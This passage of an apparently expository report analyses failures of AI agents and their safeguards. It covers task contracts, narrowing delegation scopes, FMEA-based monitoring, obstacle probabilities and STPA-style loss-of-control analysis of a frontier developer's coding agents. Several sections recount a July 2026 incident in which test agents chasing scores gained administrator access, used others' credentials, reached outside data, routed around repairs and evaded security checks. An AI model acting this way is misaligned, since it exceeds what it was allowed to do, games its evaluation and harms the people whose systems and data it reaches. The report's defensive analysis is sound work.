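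For Ines, the attacker might be a client's competitor who wants a product manual in order to copy the product. The competitor could get it by having an address added to the manual's list. To do that, the competitor can write to Ines posing as a new employee of the client, which is the anti-requirement. The vulnerability is that Ines adds addresses without phoning the client. She can't stop the competitor from writing, but she can phone the client before she adds an address.

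### Fault, attacker or neither

There is a good case for treating a score-seeking agent as a faulty component rather than an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found no malicious intent and that a Hugging Face employee who worked on its postmortem concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The behaviour also had causes that a developer can change. OpenAI found that probing outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, whereas a system prompt would hardly deter a determined attacker.

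Unlike an ordinary mechanical fault, an agent can search for a way around a repair. OpenAI's agents found another way onto the internet within days of the repairs in early July. They also shared discoveries and worked around automated security checks. Risk calculations usually assume that barriers fail independently, so that if each of three barriers fails in 1% of cases, all three fail together in one case in a million. That assumption is wrong when an agent keeps trying until it finds a combination that works. OpenAI draws a similar lesson and wants several independent controls for each security objective, because it assumes that models may find unknown vulnerabilities in any one of them.

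Neither "broken part" nor "intruder" describes the agents completely. They did not aim to cause Hugging Face's losses, and their main goal, to pass the test, came from OpenAI. "Optimising a score" is also an incomplete description, because some agents risked or gave up their own tasks to get information for the others. In an exchange that would be odd for either a broken part or an intruder, one agent asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

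The main difficulty for an analyst is answering van Lamsweerde's question about who would want the anti-goal. Before July, an analyst could reasonably have said that nobody would want test agents to read Hugging Face's private data. The method works better if the tree starts from the agent's task and the analyst asks how an agent could pass without solving it as intended. The agent could learn how the scorer decides by reading records of earlier runs, which it could reach by getting into wherever they are stored. These steps are easy to list in hindsight, but their starting point, that some tasks might have no solution, was already visible in OpenAI's own results.

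Whether to describe an agent's behavior as an attack or a fault can depend on the decision being made. Barriers have to withstand attempts as persistent as an attacker's, while a developer who wants the agent to make fewer attempts to get past them should look for causes in training and task design, as with a fault.

### Authorising changes to the plan

If an agent writes its own subgoals, software can check them before the agent acts on them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, propose the following procedure:

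1. The person in charge, or a trusted policy service, approves a task contract. It lists the states that must hold at the end, the states that must never occur, the resources and time available, outstanding duties, and the permitted sequences of effects.
2. To create, replace or delegate a subgoal, or to combine the results of several, the agent submits a structured description and a witness, which is evidence that the new plan stays within the old one.
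3. A checker outside the model compares every way of completing the subgoal with what its parent goals still permit. It also checks resources, duties and the condition for calling the subgoal finished.
4. The checker allows the change, denies it, or reports that it cannot decide. The change takes effect only if the checker allows it.
5. The software checks each effect again immediately before it happens. If the policy or the relevant facts have changed since the approval, the agent needs a new one.

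The agent's explanations in ordinary language carry no weight at any point.

In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent has to diagnose a failed software deployment. It may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and send production traffic to the selected version, but it must never send traffic to an unreviewed version. So "select, review, route" is permitted, while "select, route" is not. A list of permitted calls cannot distinguish these sequences, because every call in the second also occurs in the first. In the bad run, the agent drops the review and replaces its completion condition with "production responds". The checker rejects this new subgoal, so the agent never routes traffic.

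The main theorem can be written with $h$ for the effects so far, $C(g)$ for the possible continuations under the current subgoal $g$, and $L$ for the sequences that the contract permits:

$$h \in L \quad \text{and} \quad h \cdot c \in L \ \text{ for every } c \in C(g)$$

The first theorem is that a compliant agent never reaches a forbidden state described in the contract. The proof needs four conditions: all protected effects pass through the checker, the model of possible continuations leaves none out, the evidence is current, and nothing can change between the last check and the effect. This is a safety property, so an agent can comply and still never finish. Under a second theorem, an agent that does finish achieves the required final states if every subgoal closes with valid evidence and no duties remain.

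Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of cases, each with one run that drifted from the task and one that did not. The full mechanism kept every drifted run from reaching a forbidden state and let all 48 of the others finish. A simpler checker that knew the history and the planned continuations stopped every forbidden sequence, but it let through 11 cases involving excessive resource use, outdated evidence or a bad combination of results. Each case came with a structured contract, so the results don't show how often a person would write the right contract for a real request. Zhu and Wang leave the translation from ordinary language out of scope, and their tests cover only one person in charge and one task at a time.

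### Authority that can only narrow

An agent may also hand part of its job to another agent. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a record of authority that software outside the model keeps for a whole session and passes down each chain of delegation. The record contains a scope with four parts: permitted resources $R$, permitted types of action $A$, permitted classes of data $D$, and forbidden combinations of actions $X$. When agent $i-1$ delegates to agent $i$, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

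$$\begin{aligned} R_i &= R_{i-1} \cap R_{\mathit{role}} & \qquad A_i &= A_{i-1} \cap A_{\mathit{role}} \\ D_i &= D_{i-1} \cap D_{\mathit{role}} & \qquad X_i &= X_{i-1} \cup X_{\mathit{role}} \end{aligned}$$

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent has only the permissions that both scopes contain and must follow the prohibitions of both. If an agent that may read, write and send delegates to one whose role allows reading and deleting, the second agent may only read.

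Each chain also has a budget that limits, among other things, the depth of delegation, irreversible effects and the "blast radius". Every resource $r$ has a blast value between 0 and 1 for the damage that its misuse could do. The resources within reach of agent $i$ are

$$BR_i = R_i \cap \{r : \mathit{blast}(r) \le \beta_i - \mathit{used}_i\}$$

where $\beta_i$ is its ceiling and $\mathit{used}_i$ is what the chain has already spent. Muruaga's monotonicity theorem is that $BR_i \subseteq BR_{i-1}$: no agent can reach more than the one that delegated to it.

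The theorem holds because $R_i$ cannot grow, $\beta_i$ cannot rise, and $\mathit{used}_i$ cannot fall. The last condition is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose an agent with a ceiling of 0.6 has used 0.2, so it can still reach resources with values up to 0.4. It delegates to an agent with a ceiling of 0.5. The second agent's limit is 0.3 if it inherits the 0.2, but if its account restarts at zero, its limit is 0.5, which exceeds the first agent's 0.4 and breaks the theorem. The theorem covers only a single chain, so two agents working in parallel for the same parent have to share one account, or each could use the whole remainder.

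A second theorem concerns combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider. If the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the software allows actions one at a time, no allowed sequence produces a forbidden outcome. However, a complete list can also block useful work. A ban on reading the calendar and then sending mail would have made Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent useless.

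The software also checks each action against a statement of intent that the person starting the session writes in advance. The statement specifies which resources and actions belong to the task, and it can narrow the scope but never widen it.

Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 cases, including cases from *AgentDojo*. In one evaluation he inserted the harmful call himself after the first legitimate one, rather than waiting for a model to fall for an attack. This tests the enforcement point fairly, because a model that resists the attack cannot improve the result. The success rate of attacks that send data out fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four *AgentDojo* environments. Checking intent cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. These last two kinds of attack are harder to stop because a single call can do the damage and may look like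 part of the task. The agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Muruaga states that the system limits what an agent may do and in which combinations, "not whether a single authorized action is the right one". For example, Ines's agent could mail the wrong draft to an approved client while staying within its scope, budget and declared intent.

### The guarantees and the July incident

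Neither proposal was in use at OpenAI in July, but the incident is a useful check on their conditions.

| Condition | Needed by | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every protected effect passes through the checks | Both | Agents reached outside systems by routes that OpenAI had not foreseen |
| Nobody compromises the checking software or its records | Both | Agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure |
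| An attacker cannot act across sessions | Muruaga | Agents from separate test runs worked together |
| An agent has only the authority that somebody passed to it | Muruaga | Agents found and used other people's credentials |

The checks could still have helped earlier. The agents did not need to break in to write the first messages in May, because they already had the necessary access. A task contract could have ruled out that use of their access if somebody had thought to restrict it to what the task required.

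### Surroundings that an agent can change

The third assumption was that the surroundings behave as expected. In London, an expert could have estimated how often radio messages got lost, because the dispatch software did not search for ways to lose them. Past failure rates are a poor guide to whether a sandbox will hold, since a more capable model will take actions that earlier models did not. The analyst has to ask whether the agent could find a way to break the assumption, and also plan for its failure.

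That plan needs a failure condition, for example "a test agent has contacted another run or any system outside the test", and a duty to stop all runs when it occurs. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June but let the run continue. A written condition would have settled in advance what the alert meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, although it had improved its detection of this behaviour with hindsight.

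The fourth assumption, that the analyst, rather than the component, breaks goals into subgoals, was false for these agents. With Zhu and Wang's checker, analysts still don't write the subgoals, but they can write the limits that every subgoal must respect. They can also specify what the agent should do when the task is impossible. OpenAI has begun to reward models in training for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping. If an agent does not behave as trained, the limits hold only as long as it cannot get around the software that checks them, which is again an assumption about the surroundings.

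## Agents in service: estimating and ranking failures

An agent in daily use makes more mistakes than anyone has time to investigate, so someone has to decide which to look at first. Engineers have long used FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) for this. They list the ways each component or step could fail, then score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They rank the failures by the product of the three scores, called the risk priority number. Failures that differ greatly in severity can get the same number. A leaked contract with scores of 9, 2 and 4 gets 72, and so does a misspelt greeting with scores of 2, 9 and 4.

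*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FMECA, a variant of FMEA that usually ranks failures by severity and probability. One example is a model that behaves deceptively because its training rewarded outputs that trick human reviewers. The paper lists the occurrence of this failure as "low but non-zero", which is too vague to use in a calculation. Language models can help to write such tables, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) notes that the models' scores are inconsistent and need human checking.

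### Ten thousand findings about one agent

FMEA normally ranks what could go wrong with a design. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank what monitoring software reports about a running agent. The test agent reads a company's documents to help an auditor find unrecorded debts. The study used ten synthetic documents for each of 120 fictional companies, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the companies, it also used a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total, for 220 runs in all.

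Boston and colleagues deliberately tested an agent with two known defects, because they believe most agents enter service only partly integrated. The agent read every document as if it were an invoice, and the step that should compare documents received nothing to compare. As a result, it never reported an error in any document.

Eight evaluators examined the logs of each run. They covered quality (is the result correct?), suitability (did the agent do the task in an appropriate way?) and efficiency (was the result worth the cost?). Some applied fixed rules, for example that the agent must process every document on the list. Others looked for outliers by calculating how many standard deviations $s$ a value $x$ is from the mean $\bar{x}$ of its group:

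$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

The group was either the documents in one run or all the other runs. Most of these evaluators reported a finding when $z$ was more than 2 in the undesirable direction.

Each finding then got one of four severity levels, adapted from a US military safety standard:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | The whole process is unreliable | Stop and escalate |
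| 2, critical | Results are materially wrong, or significant findings are missing | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on the result |
| 3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Periodic sampling |
| 4, negligible | Little effect | Automatic handling, or none for now |

In the full method, risk depends on severity, probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects and for how long). Exposure replaces FMEA's detection score, which seems reasonable for failures that a monitor has already detected.

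The evaluators produced 10,453 findings:

| What the evaluators compared | Findings | Level | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents within a run | 10,136 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Whole runs with each other | 74 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Whole runs with each other | 23 | 2 | A person |
| Documents expected and processed | 220 | 2 | A person |

People therefore had to look at 243 findings, about one in 43. Of these, 220 came from a fault in the test. The simulator had counted hidden files left by a Mac, so it expected twenty documents per run when there were ten. That left 23 to investigate.

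The right findings probably did not reach them. The experiment routed findings by severity alone, and each evaluator came with a suggested severity, so the ranking was largely set before the agent ran. Almost all the Level 3 findings came from one evaluator, which had detected that the agent was reading every document as an invoice. An agent with that defect could hardly find errors in the other documents, and Boston and colleagues define missing significant findings as Level 2. Including probability and exposure might have corrected the ranking, because the defect affected every run.

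The planted errors made no difference to the findings. Boston and colleagues had expected more variation in runs with errors but did not find it, because the agent's own defects hid any effect of the errors. They conclude that companies should start monitoring early and repair such defects before trying to detect individual errors. The experiment supports this advice, but it can't show that the ranking would pick out serious errors in a working agent.

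Outlier tests also fail when every document in a run is equally wrong, because none of them stands out. In a sample of ten, $z$ can never exceed 2.85, however extreme one value is. This probably explains why a timing evaluator with a threshold of 3 reported nothing in 220 runs.

Severity can also be assigned case by case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read the record of a run, classify each error and rate its severity from 0 to 10. The rating takes account of context, so the same wrong address can get a low score on a newsletter and a high one on a contract. But rating each case separately brings back the problem of inconsistent scores.

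### From obstacles to a success rate

A ranking does not tell Ines whether her agent is reliable enough. For that she needs probabilities, and an obstacle tree can carry them. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, a thesis supervised by van Lamsweerde, develops the method that the two had published in 2013:

1. The analyst sets a required satisfaction rate for each important goal, such as 95% of cases.
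2. Experts estimate the probability of the lowest-level obstacles, from data where there are any.
3. The analyst combines these estimates up the tree to get the probability $P(G)$ that the goal $G$ holds.
4. If $P(G)$ is below the required rate, the difference shows how serious the shortfall is.

If any one of several obstacles is enough to defeat the goal, and they are independent, the goal holds only when all of them stay away:

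$$P(G) = (1 - P(O_1)) \times (1 - P(O_2)) \times \ldots$$

Suppose Ines wants each client to get the right document at an approved address. In 1% of runs the address list is out of date, and in 2% the agent attaches the wrong draft. The goal holds in $0.99 \times 0.98 = 97.02\%$ of runs. If she requires 98%, the agent is almost one percentage point short. Keeping the address list current would raise the rate to exactly 98%, and eliminating the wrong drafts would raise it to 99%, so she should probably start with the drafts.

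Looking at obstacles one at a time can miss some that matter. In Cailliau's main example, a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel, three obstacles were each enough to push the main goal below its required rate. Of the 91 possible pairs of obstacles, 39 were enough, and three of those pairs contained no obstacle that was enough on its own.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates at the bottom of the tree. Fahmideh, Beydoun and Low (2020), in *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services*, apply the method to moving a company's data to Amazon's servers. They give slow uploads a probability of 20%, apparently based on a week in which one of ten batches took more than a day. One slow batch in ten is compatible with any rate from about 0.3% to 45%. Cailliau's method lets experts state their uncertainty and calculates the probability that the goal will miss its required rate. In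 the fuel-pool example, one countermeasure, repairing the cooling system, reduced that probability from about 90% to 3%.

### When obstacles share a cause

The figure of 97.02% assumes that the two obstacles are independent, but they may not be. If Ines falls behind with her filing, for example, the lists go out of date and the folders fill up with old drafts at the same time. The table keeps the rates at 1% and 2% and changes only how often the obstacles occur together. The second row covers a different case, in which the goal fails only if both things go wrong, such as when someone makes an error and the check that should catch it misses it.

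| Goal holds in | Independent | A shared cause brings about both in 0.5% of runs | The rarer one never occurs without the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one defeats the goal | 97.02% | 97.51% | 98% |
| Only both together defeat it | 99.98% | 99.49% | 99% |

If either obstacle alone can cause failure, a shared cause slightly lowers the overall failure rate because the two obstacles tend to occur in the same runs. But a shared cause behind an error and the safeguard meant to catch it raises the failure rate from 0.02% to as much as 1%. An analyst who has to guess whether events are independent should therefore worry much more about an error and its safeguard than about two separate errors.

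If Ines has a second copy of the same model check the attachments, her case will probably be closer to the right-hand column, because agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this general problem monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

Obstacles that appear in several places in a tree cause a related arithmetic error. In the fuel-pool model, a power cut stops both the pump and the valve. If a power cut has a probability of 4%, calculating each branch separately and multiplying gives a $0.96 \times 0.96$, or about 92%, probability of meeting the goal. The correct answer is 96%, because there is only one power cut. Cailliau avoids the double counting by listing every combination of lowest-level obstacles that defeats the goal before calculating the probability.

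### How many runs a low rate needs

Ines can estimate how often common failures happen by counting them. If the agent answers forty messages a day and attaches the wrong draft to 2% of them, she can expect to hear of about four cases in a working week, provided that clients report them.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. As with the airline agent, Ines would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, all similar to the agent's real work, to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure raises the number of runs needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. At forty messages a day, even 3,000 runs would take 75 days, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

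### Updates, new tasks and attackers

Suppose the agent has completed 3,000 runs without a failure when it switches to a new version of the model that fails in 1% of runs. After another 300 runs, it will have failed about three times. The average since the start is 3 in 3,300, or 0.09%, so the failure rate still appears to be below 0.1%. Restarting the count with each version would show the change. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulations to gradually greater exposure to real harm. A new version could go through the same stages before it gets the old one's permissions.

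The failure rate can also rise even if the model stays the same. Suppose the agent fails on 0.02% of ordinary requests but 2% of forwarded ones. If 1% of requests are forwarded, the overall failure rate is about 0.04%. If a large client starts forwarding everything and that share rises to 20%, the overall rate increases about tenfold, to about 0.42%.

Cailliau's definitions help here because they define the rate of an obstacle as its highest probability in any state of the system, rather than its average. An obstacle with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% in three states has a rate of 90%. Ines would then have to plan for a rate of 2% from the beginning, but only if somebody had thought to treat forwarded requests separately.

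Cailliau also has software recalculate the rates while the system runs. His example is a flood warning system that can measure a river's speed with ultrasound or a camera. The software counts how often each obstacle occurs, updates the probability that the main goal is met, and switches to another prepared countermeasure if that probability falls below the required rate. Ines's agent could also switch to asking for confirmation. This works for gradual changes and for failures that somebody notices, but the software can count a leak only after it has happened.

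An average failure rate is almost useless when someone is attacking the agent. An attacker who knows that forwarded requests confuse the agent will send only those. An attacker who doesn't know this can keep trying until something works. If a malicious email succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone who sends 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same calculation used for the test of 3,000 runs.

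### A score for the remaining risk

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, assume an adversary from the outset. They describe an attack as a path through the system. In the case of a bank's agent that processes loan documents, a corrupted record leads to a wrong decision, a late review fails to stop it, and the error spreads to the bank's dealings with customers. Each path gets a risk score:

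$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F \times R_i \times E \times S \times A}{K}$$

$F$ is the frequency of attacks, $R_i$ how easily attackers can reach the path, $E$ how easily they can exploit it, $S$ the severity of the final outcome, and $A$ how far the damage spreads on the way. $K$ measures the effect of the controls. It is the probability of a catastrophe within a set time under baseline controls, divided by the same probability under the controls the analyst is assessing. Both probabilities come from a Markov model, in which the system moves at given rates between states such as "compromised", "detected", "contained" and "catastrophic". The analyst can add a second term for time the system spends in a degraded state that no one can see.

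For the bank's agent, the model gives a 22% probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds and a $K$ of about 1.34, so under baseline controls the probability would be about 30%. No real bank could operate with such figures, and Karim and colleagues say that the scores are useful only for comparison. For example, weakening detection raised the bank agent's score more than weakening response or recovery did, which suggests spending on detection first, as long as the assigned rates are roughly right.

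The framework handles some of the three kinds of change better than others. A new task requires a new path with new values, but the formula stays the same. Nothing in the formula represents a model update, so somebody has to notice the update and estimate the rates again. $F$, $R_i$ and $E$ account for attackers, but the score is for one fixed path, and an attacker who finds it well defended can look for another that nobody has listed. Karim and colleagues also treat the terms in the numerator as independent, an assumption they want to change in later work. It fits attacks poorly, because attackers will try most often where a path is easy to exploit and the damage is great.

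### Limits that do not depend on a rate

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, think probabilistic risk analysis is impractical at present for most systems built on language models. The method multiplies the frequency of each possible event by its consequences and adds up the results, so analysts must list the events and estimate how often they occur. Analysts can do neither when the technology is new and adversaries adapt. Gutfraind and Bier recommend methods that other fields use in this situation, such as safety margins, several different layers of defence, and designs that go into a safe state when something unexpected happens. They draw on a catalogue of more than a hundred such methods. An earlier project searched the catalogue for ways to reduce a language model's false statements and judged 15% of the entries both highly promising and new to the project.

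The simplest limit of this kind is to forbid an action whatever its estimated failure rate. To see when this makes sense, let $b$ be what the agent saves each time it takes the action without asking, and $L$ the loss if it does so wrongly. Taking the action without asking is worthwhile on average only if the failure rate is below $b/L$. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes about $3L/b$ runs without a failure.

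Suppose permanently deleting a file saves Ines one euro compared with archiving it, and losing the only signed copy of a contract would cost her €100,000. Letting the agent delete files would save her money only if its rate of wrong deletions were below one in 100,000, and she would need about 300,000 clean deletions to show that it was. At ten deletions a day, that would take about 80 years. She can forbid deletion today at a cost of only one euro per file. A ban applied by an enforcement point also holds after a model update, for new tasks and against an attacker who has fooled the model, unless the agent finds a way around the enforcement point.

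Prohibiting an action is less attractive when that action is the agent's job. Ines can't forbid all email, and each restriction on it delays some client's document. Gutfraind and Bier accept that using probabilities may lead to cheaper protection once there are enough data. Ines will soon have enough data on wrong drafts, because they are frequent and she can usually correct them with a second email.

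The fifth assumption, that analysts can estimate the likelihood of failure, therefore holds for an agent's common and minor errors, as long as the model and the work stay much the same, but not for the rare and irreversible errors that Ines most needs to know about. If she wants to promise a client that no contract will be lost in 99.999% of cases, she has to base that promise on parts whose reliability she can establish without testing the model, such as a separate backup or a few lines of code that block deletions.

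## A developer's internal coding agents: who sets and revises permissions

Ines writes her own rules and can change a ban on deletions if it proves too strict. In a company where hundreds of engineers use coding agents, one team may write the list of permitted commands, another may run the software that applies it, and a third may grant exceptions. If nobody is responsible for the list as a whole, the software will keep applying it long after it stops making sense.

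Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse this problem at a company that develops frontier AI models and also uses them as coding agents. The agents can write to the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps to the software that trains and tests them. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed this generic company from laws and from the safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards of developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It already has many safeguards. Software monitors the agents' sessions, people review code before it enters the shared codebase, commands outside an allowlist usually need approval, and at least some agents run in sandboxes.

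Carlucci and colleagues define "loss of control" as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. This is narrower than humanity permanently losing its hold over AI, which the term is often used to mean.

### Why these methods

Carlucci and colleagues wanted methods that find hazards even when every part works. They set aside fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event, FMEA because it examines components one at a time, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined process steps and no adversary. They also decided against estimating probabilities, since no catastrophe of this kind has happened and there is no accepted way to break one down into steps.

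They chose STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM. Researchers had already used STPA a little in this field. For example, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that help analysts find AI-related causes of failure in each part of a control loop.

The choice is open to dispute. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* adapts fault trees and FMEA to advanced AI rather than rejecting them. The objection that HAZOP does not account for adversaries also applies to FRAM. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately works around its controls. OpenAI's test agents did that in July, a few weeks after the study appeared.

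### Looking for missing owners

STECA stands for Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis. Cody Fleming developed it in his doctoral thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), under Nancy Leveson's supervision, for projects that are too young for STPA because they have no detailed design yet. The analyst works from a concept of operations, an ordinary-language description of who will do what once the system is running:

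1. For each passage, the analyst asks who or what is acting, and whether it is a controller, an actuator, a sensor or the process under control.
2. The analyst assembles the answers into control loops, and the loops into a control structure.
3. The analyst then looks for safety duties that nobody has or that conflict with other goals, for loops without feedback or a means of acting, and for controllers who could give the same process contradictory commands.

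Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, apply this kind of analysis to a planned American system in which aircraft follow computed paths through space and time. Air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart and keep each one on its path. These duties conflict when another aircraft is in the way of one that needs to return to its path, so the analysis produces a requirement that separation takes precedence. An older hazard analysis of the same system gave "human error" as a cause, which is too vague to help a designer much.

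AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public documents. They turned it into a table of 21 control relationships, each with a controller, an action, a process and a feedback channel. Where the documents lacked information, they wrote "absent" instead of guessing. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies this way.

The documents cover monitoring and code review in some detail, and the gaps there mostly concern capacity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. There is much less about who decides what the safeguards should enforce. Four control actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

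- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the agents may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also specify no feedback for the first three, so even if somebody has the job, an outsider cannot tell how that person would know when to act.

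The documents describe access control, the command allowlist, the sandbox, and automated tests that flag code changes that would weaken security, but they also do not specify who writes the rules these four mechanisms apply. Suppose a company grants its agents forty exceptions in a year, each for a good reason. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so unless somebody is responsible for the allowlist, nobody may ever check what an agent could do with all forty together.

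Carlucci and colleagues also report that an executive safety officer may authorise temporary internal deployment of a model before its audit is complete, but they find no named person who may reduce the scope of a deployment. Their own table weakens this claim, because it gives the same officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" deployment scope. There still seems to be no named person who can withdraw a permission quickly after the agents have started using it, which is a narrower gap but an important one.

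These are all gaps in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that a developer may have an owner for every policy without saying so. The generic company could also look more complete than a real one, because a safeguard counts as present if only some of the developers' documents mention it. An outsider who applied STECA to a single developer might therefore find more than 50 gaps, though someone inside the company might be able to close most of them quickly by naming who owns each policy.

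### One hazard and its constraints

In their STPA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues list six losses and eight hazards. They examine in detail the hazard that safeguards do not match the capability or autonomy of the model in use. This could happen overnight if a company replaces a model with a stronger one and changes nothing else.

They derive three constraints from this hazard. The safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. If they fall short, the system must detect this and either upgrade them or restrict the model to what they can cover. If losses have occurred, the system must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and keep it switched off until somebody has validated new safeguards.

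Like "answer every client eventually", the second constraint lacks a deadline. With a deadline $d$ for a model $m$ and safeguards $s$, it becomes

$$\mathit{InUse}(m) \land \neg \mathit{Covers}(s, m) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le d}\, [\mathit{Upgraded}(s, m) \lor \mathit{Restricted}(m, s)]$$

The constraint also needs an owner, because "the system must detect" doesn't assign the job to anyone. Both remedies revise permissions. Upgrading the safeguards requires someone authorized to rewrite the allowlist or the sandbox rules, and restricting the model requires someone authorized to narrow its use. The STECA analysis did not find these roles in the documents, so an outsider can't check whether anyone can satisfy the constraint.

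The study's control structure has three controllers: an oversight team, the software engineer who uses the agent, and the agent itself. The oversight team can stop an agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can stop the agent, give it instructions and change its permissions. The engineer is therefore expected to tighten the agent's permissions even though doing so will slow down their own work.

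Among the unsafe control actions is an engineer who leaves an agent with more access than its task requires, or who removes the access only when the task is over. The study offers several causes:

- The engineer knows what would be safe but would pay a price for doing it.
- The usual screen does not show which permissions the agent has.
- The engineer changes the policy, but the agent still holds a credential issued under the old one.

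The last of these would have been familiar to PocketOS, where the agent's real permissions depended on a forgotten token.

A language model drafted about 250 such scenarios, the researchers checked them, and another instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. Carlucci and colleagues describe the results as candidates and do not rank them because they had no data on frequency or consequences. They add that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents. Giving the oversight team power over permissions, for example, would remove the conflict of interest but create a different problem, because that team knows less about what each task requires.

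### A correct command that comes too late

One of the unsafe control actions for the mismatched safeguards is that the oversight team stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen even if everyone involved acts correctly. In one scenario, the team knows it should stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, the warning exists but is still in a queue.

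Measured from the moment of the dangerous action, an intervention is useful only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

(The study's own wording is that the delay must be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity". That compares a time with a speed, but this inequality is presumably what it means.)

According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews a session after it has ended, and where the documents give a figure, a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes later. If an agent makes a dangerous change ten minutes into a two-hour session, a reviewer would see it about 140 minutes after the change, even if the monitor works perfectly. By then other software may have incorporated the change, and stopping the agent will not remove it. A warning can also arrive after a colleague has approved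 the code, when it can help the investigation but is too late to inform the approval.

A company can shorten the left side of the inequality by letting one person on duty stop an agent without a meeting. It can also lengthen the right side by slowing the agent down or holding back its output until oversight has caught up, as Carlucci and colleagues propose. The 48-hour delay that Railway added to deletions works the same way.

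The study also lists drawbacks of stopping an agent quickly. Stopping it halfway through an operation can leave a system in a corrupted state, and after a false alarm, people may be slower to act on the next warning.

### How routine work weakens safeguards

Analysts use STPA to examine the controls as designed, and FRAM, which Erik Hollnagel developed, to examine how those controls change in everyday use. In FRAM, the analyst describes work as a set of functions, each with up to six aspects: input (what starts it), output (what it produces), preconditions (what must be true beforehand), resources (what it consumes), control (what regulates it) and time (how long it has). When one function's output is another's input, resource or control, variation in the first affects the second.

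In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015) applied FRAM to two draft guidelines for intensive care units. In Denmark, doctors and nurses spent an hour and a half modelling the transfer of patients to an ordinary ward. They realised that the guideline, which had looked ready to use, depended on a joint meeting at short notice, and they thought this was unrealistic. Modelling the transfer also raised the question of who had the authority to set its date.

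Carlucci and colleagues model the AI company with six functions. Four are everyday work: engineers give agents tasks, agents write and run code, reviewers and automated tests determine what enters the codebase, and monitors watch for problems. Of the other two, one supplies infrastructure and the other sets policies. The policy function regulates all four everyday functions, so if it drifts, they all drift in the same direction.

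The drift can happen through a series of reasonable adjustments, each of which slightly reduces the safety margin. Engineers ask for exceptions to get their work done, and the exceptions accumulate. The monitoring team removes rules that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same.

This is worse than it looks to the people involved, because the safeguards' miss rates multiply. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous changes. All three then miss the same change in one case in a thousand. If each becomes laxer and misses 20%, all three miss it in eight cases in a thousand, so the company's risk increases eightfold while each team sees only its own error rate double.

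The study describes three other ways in which good controls can weaken:

- **A new model.** The monitors still have settings that suited the old one, so the gap opens in a day.
- **A codebase full of the agents' work.** Agents write code, tests and documentation, and later agents and reviewers use these as the standard for what is normal. A systematic mistake can end up in the tests that should catch it.
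- **Persuasive explanations.** Reviewers receive the code together with the agent's account of it, and tend to check whether the code fits the account. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can do this, much as Grigorev did with `terraform destroy`.

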